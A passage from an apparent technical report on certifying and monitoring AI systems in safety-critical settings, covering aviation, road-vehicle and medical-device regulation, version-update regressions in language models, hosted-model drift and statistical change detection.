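EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements.

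EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also explores operations in which the human is remote or absent. Applicants do not have to wait for final rules, because EASA can set special conditions for an individual project. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency had already used its concept papers to do so.

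Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the proposed rules and considers "black box" systems unsuitable. EASA responds by requiring explanations suited to each audience, so that a pilot can interpret an output and an engineer can look for regions where the system performs poorly. These explanations may help people find systematic failures, but they don't show how often those failures will occur.

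Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In committee slides on a draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment. For airborne equipment, the draft covers nothing more critical than level C, which is also EASA's limit. For some ground equipment, it allows a more critical level than EASA's 2024 guidance accepts.

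The committee wants a new standard because engineers can trace ordinary source code back to a requirement but cannot do this for the inner design of a trained network. The draft therefore sets objectives for the data, the training and the tests. The slides state that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also treat safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means meeting those thresholds. If a threshold allowed one missed runway in 1,000, a detector that met it would be correct, and the rest of the aircraft would have to compensate for the misses.

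The slides gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have a standard before official examples of how to apply it.

### Road vehicles: a declared domain and a careful driver

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers itself and controls its speed while the driver stays available to take over. In countries that apply it, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The manufacturer declares the ODD within limits the regulation sets. The system may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit for the system was originally 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised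 it to 130 km/h.

The car must recognize when it is about to leave its ODD and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself, normally after waiting at least ten seconds. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads.

Inside the ODD, the regulation sets requirements for particular situations instead of a failure rate. For example, another car may cut in front at a lower speed. In the regulation's original version, the automated car must avoid a collision if the other car has been visibly moving over for at least 0.72 seconds and the time left before impact is more than

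v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in meters per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 meters per second squared, and the second for a delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An inspector can check this on a track, but a few successful runs do not reveal how often the car's perception will miss a vehicle that cuts in.

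The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives one death in 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole vehicle, although manufacturers may propose other measures. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's driverless total as of June 2026. A manufacturer therefore has to combine road data with simulation, tests and arguments about the design, and the result depends on how well the simulation matches the road.

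The United States has no equivalent national approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and states can set conditions for driverless service, as California does when it approves changes to Waymo's ODD.

### Unsafe without a fault

In low sun, the hospital shuttle drives toward the pedestrian even though its camera works and its software runs as written, so the failure would not count as a malfunction in the usual sense. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that arises because the intended design is inadequate for the conditions, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

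ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Low sun becomes a known hazard once testing reveals it, and engineers can then improve the detector or exclude low sun from the ODD. The patient with the IV stand is an unknown hazard until somebody thinks of the case or encounters it. The developer searches for such cases and then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

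ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach and that of ISO 26262 to AI in vehicles. It adds requirements for the data sets and for an argument that connects the tests to the safety claim. Neither document sets one acceptable failure rate for all neural networks, so the developer has to justify a target for each use.

The approach suits learning systems because most of their failures are of this kind. Its weakness is that nobody can count unknown hazards directly.

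### Medicine: a measured error rate for a stated population

A medical device's ODD appears mostly in its "indications for use", which specify the disease, the patients, the setting and sometimes the equipment. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first authorized device of its kind to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

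The authorization covered adults 22 or older who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. It specified one camera model, the Topcon NW400. It excluded pregnant patients, because their retinopathy can worsen quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The software could return a positive result, with advice to see an eye specialist, or a negative one, with advice to repeat the test in 12 months. It could also reject the photographs as too poor to use. The authorized algorithm was locked, so it did not learn from the patients it screened.

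Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind this decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading center, which used more detailed images. The FDA's figures for the 819 patients in the main analysis were:

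| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |
| Correct | 87.4% | 89.5% |

The targets were 85 percent for patients with the disease and 82.5 percent for those without it. Only 198 patients had the disease, so the 95 percent interval for that group's result is wide, from about 82 to 91 percent, and the true figure could be below the target.

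These rates give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) only when combined with an operational profile. In the trial, 24 percent of patients had the disease, and the software missed about 31 cases and raised about 79 false alarms per 1,000 patients. In a clinic where 10 percent have the disease, the same software would miss about 13 cases and raise about 94 false alarms per 1,000 patients.

For a learned component, the FDA accepted a measured error rate that would be unacceptable in a shuttle's pedestrian detector. Each image is a well-defined demand, experts can establish the right answer, and a few hundred patients are enough to measure errors this common. A missed case can also be caught at the next screening, although the same frozen software may well miss it again in the same eye.

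The trial also can't establish how the software performs with another camera or in a different population, and it is too small to give precise rates for small subgroups. Manufacturers have to report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but a patient who gets a false negative may not discover the error for a year or more. To change the software later, a developer needs further review or a plan that the FDA approved in advance.

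### Deciding when a safeguard is necessary

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, helps engineers in any industry decide how to use AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards do not. For Class III, no known set of methods can provide adequate assurance.

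The report separately considers what the AI does. A network that commands the shuttle's emergency brake is part of the safety function, but one that plans a comfortable route is not, provided engineers isolate it so that its errors cannot affect the brake. The same network could therefore be acceptable for route planning but not for braking. If nobody can adequately assure a network, the practical choice is to keep it out of the safety function and have a conventional controller or monitor enforce the limits.

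A separate draft, ISO/IEC TS 25570, is meant to address how to assess AI reliability. Until ISO and IEC publish it, certifiers cannot treat it as a settled method for turning test results into a failure probability.

### Numbers, process and safeguards

The three sectors combine these kinds of evidence differently.

| | Declared | Demonstrated | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, under EASA's 2024 guidance | Domains for the system and the learned component | Coverage, learning assurance and, where needed, failure probabilities | Inputs outside either domain, and performance in service |
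| Road, under UN Regulation No. 157 | Roads, speeds and other limits | Set maneuvers, audits and road tests | The ODD's limits, the driver's availability, and a record of handovers |
| Medicine, in the IDx-DR case | Patients, disease, setting and camera | Error rates in a clinical trial | Image quality, and reports of harm or malfunction |

The best argument for requiring a number is that it measures what users care about. A developer can follow every step of a process and still produce a detector that misses one pedestrian in 50. But a regulator can insist on a direct measurement only where it tolerates fairly common failures. The FDA could rely on a trial because it was willing to accept errors in about one patient in ten.

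Process evidence can reveal some faults that a test of feasible size would miss. If a reviewer finds that the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, engineers can correct this without waiting for a failure. EASA (2026) argues that a learned model's behavior cannot be separated from its data and training, so regulators need to examine both. The main objection to process evidence is that nobody has established how much a given process lowers the failure rate, so a level C process does not by itself show that a network fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

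A conventional safeguard, such as an emergency brake with its own sensors, is most attractive when the learned component's failure rate is too uncertain to accept and a simple instrument can detect the danger. It would not have helped IDx-DR, because no simple instrument can detect a diseased retina. IDx-DR relied instead on withholding results for poor images and on referral to a specialist.

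## When does the evidence stop being valid?

The error rates from the IDx-DR trial don't automatically apply to a retrained algorithm or a different group of patients. Any reliability claim has the same limit, and what an operator has to redo after a change depends on which part of the claim the change affects.

A change can affect how often each demand occurs, whether the system fails on it, or both. The table shows four kinds of change for the billing assistant:

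| What changes | Example | What stops being valid | What the company can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The company switches to a newer model | Every measured failure rate | The test questions and the mix of demands |
| The use | More customers ask about roaming | The mix of demands | The failure rate for each kind of question |
| The world inside the domain | A new rule changes how late fees work | Failure rates for the affected questions | Failure rates for the other questions |
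| The boundary | The service opens to business customers | Any claim that covers the added customers | The evidence about residential customers |

The middle rows match two standard terms used in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026). Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and the right outputs. The late-fee rule causes concept drift. Customers ask the question in the same words, but a frozen assistant that answered it correctly in May is wrong in June.

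A change in use is the easiest kind of change to correct for. Suppose the assistant fails on 6 percent of roaming questions and 1 percent of all others. If roaming grows from 5 to 15 percent of questions, the overall failure rate rises from 1.25 to 1.75 percent. The company can calculate this without new tests if it recorded the two rates separately.

### Updates that break correct answers

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose the old version fails on 200 of 10,000 questions and the new one fails on 100. Fifty of those 100 may be questions that the old version answered correctly, and customers who relied on those answers will find that the service got worse.

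Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict which questions a model would answer correctly before an update but incorrectly after it. They studied six updates of open-weight models on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

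No signal worked best in every case. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was the best guide. Among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly, it ranked a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82 to 85 percent of the time. Without knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, which an operator often doesn't, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, where 50 percent is chance. On harder mathematics and on programming, measuring how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often, though the best measure varied from one update to another.

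Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This repaired some broken answers but lost some that only the new model got right. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems in a set of 164. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. Several of the signals also require access to a model's internal values, which hosted services don't provide.

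An operator who can't predict which answers an update will break has to test for failures. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, setting a threshold for each group, and blocking any update that falls short of one. A single average across all the tests could hide a serious regression in one group.

One test gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable across versions, but the output of tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, did not. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its results in extra data.

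The study was small, and the researchers entered the prompts by hand on Claude's website, ran each one three to five times and chose their thresholds by intuition. They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they interpret this as a sign of an unannounced change. Chance could also explain it. A prompt with a constant 10 percent failure rate would produce five clean runs followed by five runs with at least one failure about 24 percent of the time.

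Thresholds are hard to set for the same reason. If an update fails only once in 1,000 demands, a rule that it must pass all 200 tests would still block it about 18 percent of the time. A looser rule would let through some updates that are worse.

Evidence about the old version does not have to go to waste. Let r be the share of demands on which the old version succeeds and the new one fails. Then

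new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + r

Suppose the company has shown that the old assistant fails on less than 1 percent of questions. It runs both versions on 3,000 fresh questions and finds none that only the new version gets wrong. By the rule of three, the rate of such questions is below about 0.1 percent, so the new version's failure rate is below about 1.1 percent. Each limit has 95 percent confidence, so the two together have at least 90 percent. The comparison saves work because reviewers only need to read the questions on which the two answers differ in substance. The company still has to run just as many questions, and it needs access to the old version.

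### Why evidence about a hosted model expires

A company that rents a model may lose access to the old version before it can compare it with the new one. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two ways that evidence about a rented model goes out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it delivers the model, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts a different one under the same name.

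Facchini asked language models from five providers whether and how much to invest in a startup. The founders differed only in name and university. The September 2025 run included four models. A year later, two of them had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under its dated name, but its overall pattern of preferences had changed. OpenAI has since scheduled the model's shutdown for January 14, 2027.

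All the models and their successors favored founders from elite universities, but the form of the preference could change substantially between versions. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often and gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds. The old audit was therefore useful for deciding what to test in the new model, but not for predicting the result.

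The provider also controls how long the evidence stays valid, because it can retire or replace the model. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both had a six-month policy for the models in the study, but both gave three months' notice. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was now sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini treated these as two models and never pooled their results, which is also the right default for reliability data.

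Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year. This works for product drift, because providers usually date those changes in their documentation. It isn't enough for version drift, because a customer may never hear of the change, so the phone company would also have to keep testing the assistant even when nothing appears to have changed.

### Detecting a change

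The basic way to detect a change is to count failures in regular samples and raise an alarm when the count is too high. Suppose the company reviews 500 random conversations a week and normally finds failures in 2 percent of them, or ten a week. The table shows three possible alarm levels, assuming the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate rises to 3% | Average delay if it rises to 4% |
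|---|---|---|---|
| 15 failures | 12 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 18 failures | 70 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 20 failures | 290 weeks | 8.0 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

A high alarm level almost eliminates false alarms and still catches a doubled failure rate within about two weeks, but it takes much longer to catch smaller changes. At the highest level, the assistant would run for two months at one and a half times its normal failure rate before anyone noticed.

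A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes sooner because it combines counts from successive weeks. To look for a rise from ten failures a week to 15, the company adds each week's count to a running total and subtracts 12.3, a value between the two rates. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Counts of 16, 15, 17 and 15 give totals of 3.7, 6.4, 11.1 and 13.8. With an alarm level of 12, the alarm would go off in the fourth week, although no single week reached 18. Here too, a higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

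A small test can easily catch a large change. Chishti and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without any editing fell from 52 percent in March 2023 to 10 percent in June. At the March rate, a test of 20 prompts would produce two or fewer working programs only about once in 10,000 such tests, so a customer could have detected the change with just one. "Without any editing" is a strict standard, because one stray formatting mark can stop a program from running. The change would have broken software that ran the answers automatically, but a person who copied the code by hand might hardly have noticed it.

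Changes in the world are often harder to detect than changes to the system, because the system and its inputs may look the same as before. Zhou notes that the accuracy of clinical prediction models can fall considerably if nobody recalibrates them. Counting failures also gives no warning until the failures are discovered, which can take a year or more for a missed case of retinopathy.

Operators can monitor inputs without waiting for anyone to judge the outputs, so a rise in roaming questions would appear within days. But input monitoring would miss the new late-fee rule, since the questions stay the same, and it would raise alarms over harmless changes such as longer greetings. The company needs to monitor both inputs and outputs. It also needs someone to read the regulator's announcements, which is a better way to catch changes with a known date than any statistic.

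### Carrying evidence into a new place or task

Suppose a second hospital wants the shuttle. About 80 percent of its trips would take place in conditions that the first hospital's tests covered, where the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The other 20 percent would use a steep ramp that the shuttle has never driven. If the failure rate on the ramp is q, the overall rate is at most

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × q

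After 299 failure-free trips on the ramp, q is below 1 percent and the overall limit is 0.28 percent. Lowering the overall limit to 0.1 percent, the first hospital's figure, would take about 3,000 failure-free trips on the ramp alone.

This calculation assumes that the shuttle fails equally often in the same listed conditions at both hospitals. It may not, because the list can leave out something that differs between the hospitals, such as the color of the staff's uniforms. The operator should therefore also run some trips in familiar conditions at the second hospital.

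Before pooling the two hospitals' data, the operator has to show that both shuttles have the same configuration and that both hospitals define and record failures in the same way. The operator also has to show that the failure rates in matching conditions are close enough that combining them wouldn't hide a problem, and a few failure-free trips at the new site aren't enough to show this.

Waymo's expansion in California shows how much data it can take to meet the last requirement. Approval to serve San Diego and Sacramento did not give the company a crash record there. The insurance institute's study found 1.3 serious crashes per million miles, over about 50 million driverless miles in four other cities. If that rate holds in a new city, there is a 27 percent chance that the first million miles there will pass without a serious crash. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is still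 7 percent.

Over 10 million miles, the expected number of crashes is 13 at the old rate and 26 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 20 crashes would detect the doubled rate about 90 percent of the time, with about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm. Pooling the new city's data with the earlier data too soon could hide the problem, because five crashes in the new city's first million miles would raise the combined rate only from about 1.3 to 1.35 per million miles.

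A new task raises the same difficulty for a language model. In October 2026, Facchini repeated the investment test on six models with six kinds of startup, from language teaching to health care. The preference for elite founders appeared in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and startup, but for five of the models it was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for one startup as for another. Facchini gave every model the startups in the same order, so some of this variation may reflect changes during the run. Even so, an auditor who had measured the preference for one kind of startup could have predicted its direction for the others but not its size.

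### Approving changes in advance

Until recently, the maker of an approved medical device usually had to choose between leaving its model unchanged and applying again for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in the original application and, if the regulator approves the plan, make them later without a new application.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the subject, describes three parts:

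- **Description of modifications:** each planned change and the performance the maker expects afterward.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

Before releasing a change, the maker checks that the plan lists it, and that the new version was built by the agreed methods and meets the agreed pass marks. If so, the maker records the change and releases it. If not, the maker has to work out whether the change needs a new application, which in most cases it will. The plans are optional, but changing one generally needs a new application too.

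IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, states that changes must stay within the device's original intended use. For example, a manufacturer might retrain a model on newer data so that it works for more of the patients it was already meant to serve. A plan should also include a way to stop the release of any change that fails its tests.

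| | Locked model | Model with an approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | One version | One version and a procedure for making certain later ones |
| Original trial results | Apply while the use and the world stay the same | Apply to the first version; each later version needs its own results |
| A known fault | Stays until the regulator reviews a new version | The maker can fix it if the plan covers the fix |
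| Main danger | The model falls behind the world | A bad update passes the tests |

Under a plan, patients depend on the procedure to catch bad updates. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the maker tries ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. A sound plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the pass mark stricter with each one.

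Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. IMDRF guards against this by expecting every new version to meet the performance requirements of the version the regulator authorized. FDA has a similar rule for makers who seek clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one. They must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan.

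IMDRF also allows plans in which each hospital gets its own version, adapted to its equipment or patients. This may improve care at each site, but hospitals with different versions can't simply pool their results, and each may have too few patients to measure its version's error rate well.

FDA's approach to devices built on generative AI is less settled. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper and asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026).

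### Freezing or updating

Freezing a system preserves the evidence about it, but also its faults. Known faults matter least when the operator can exclude the conditions that trigger them from the domain. The hospital shuttle fails in low sun, but it doesn't need a new network to avoid those failures because a timetable can keep it parked at those hours. The shuttle also has a fault around patients with IV stands, and no timetable or light meter can keep it away from them, so fixing that fault means changing the system.

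The rarer a fault is, the harder it is to show that fixing it does more good than harm. If the shuttle fails to recognize a patient with an IV stand on one trip in 10,000, a retrained network is an improvement only if it causes new failures less often than that. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 trips without a new failure. The hospital could replay recorded trips through both networks, which is much faster than driving them, but the recordings would have to include the situations the new network handles badly. An operator may reasonably install the fix with less evidence, but the claim about the old network's reliability then no longer applies to the vehicle in service.

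Freezing a system also becomes riskier as the world changes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give the example of a clinical assistant that runs offline inside a hospital. It protects patients' privacy perfectly but becomes dangerous if its medical evidence is out of date. They suggest narrowing its scope, showing users how recent its evidence is, and having it abstain or call a clinician more readily.

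They also argue that developers should not change a model's weights every time it needs new information. The phone company can freeze the language model and replace the price list each month. The price list is still part of the configuration, but the company knows which entries changed and can retest the questions that depend on them. Retraining can change the answer to any question, so the company would not know which ones to retest.

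An operator who freezes a system can build a margin for drift into the original claim. Suppose a billing assistant's failure rate must stay below 2.5 percent, and past experience suggests that it rises by 0.1 percentage points a month as prices and policies change. A test result just below 2.5 percent could be out of date within weeks. For the claim to last six months, the operator has to show a rate below 1.9 percent at the start and keep checking that the rate rises no faster than assumed.
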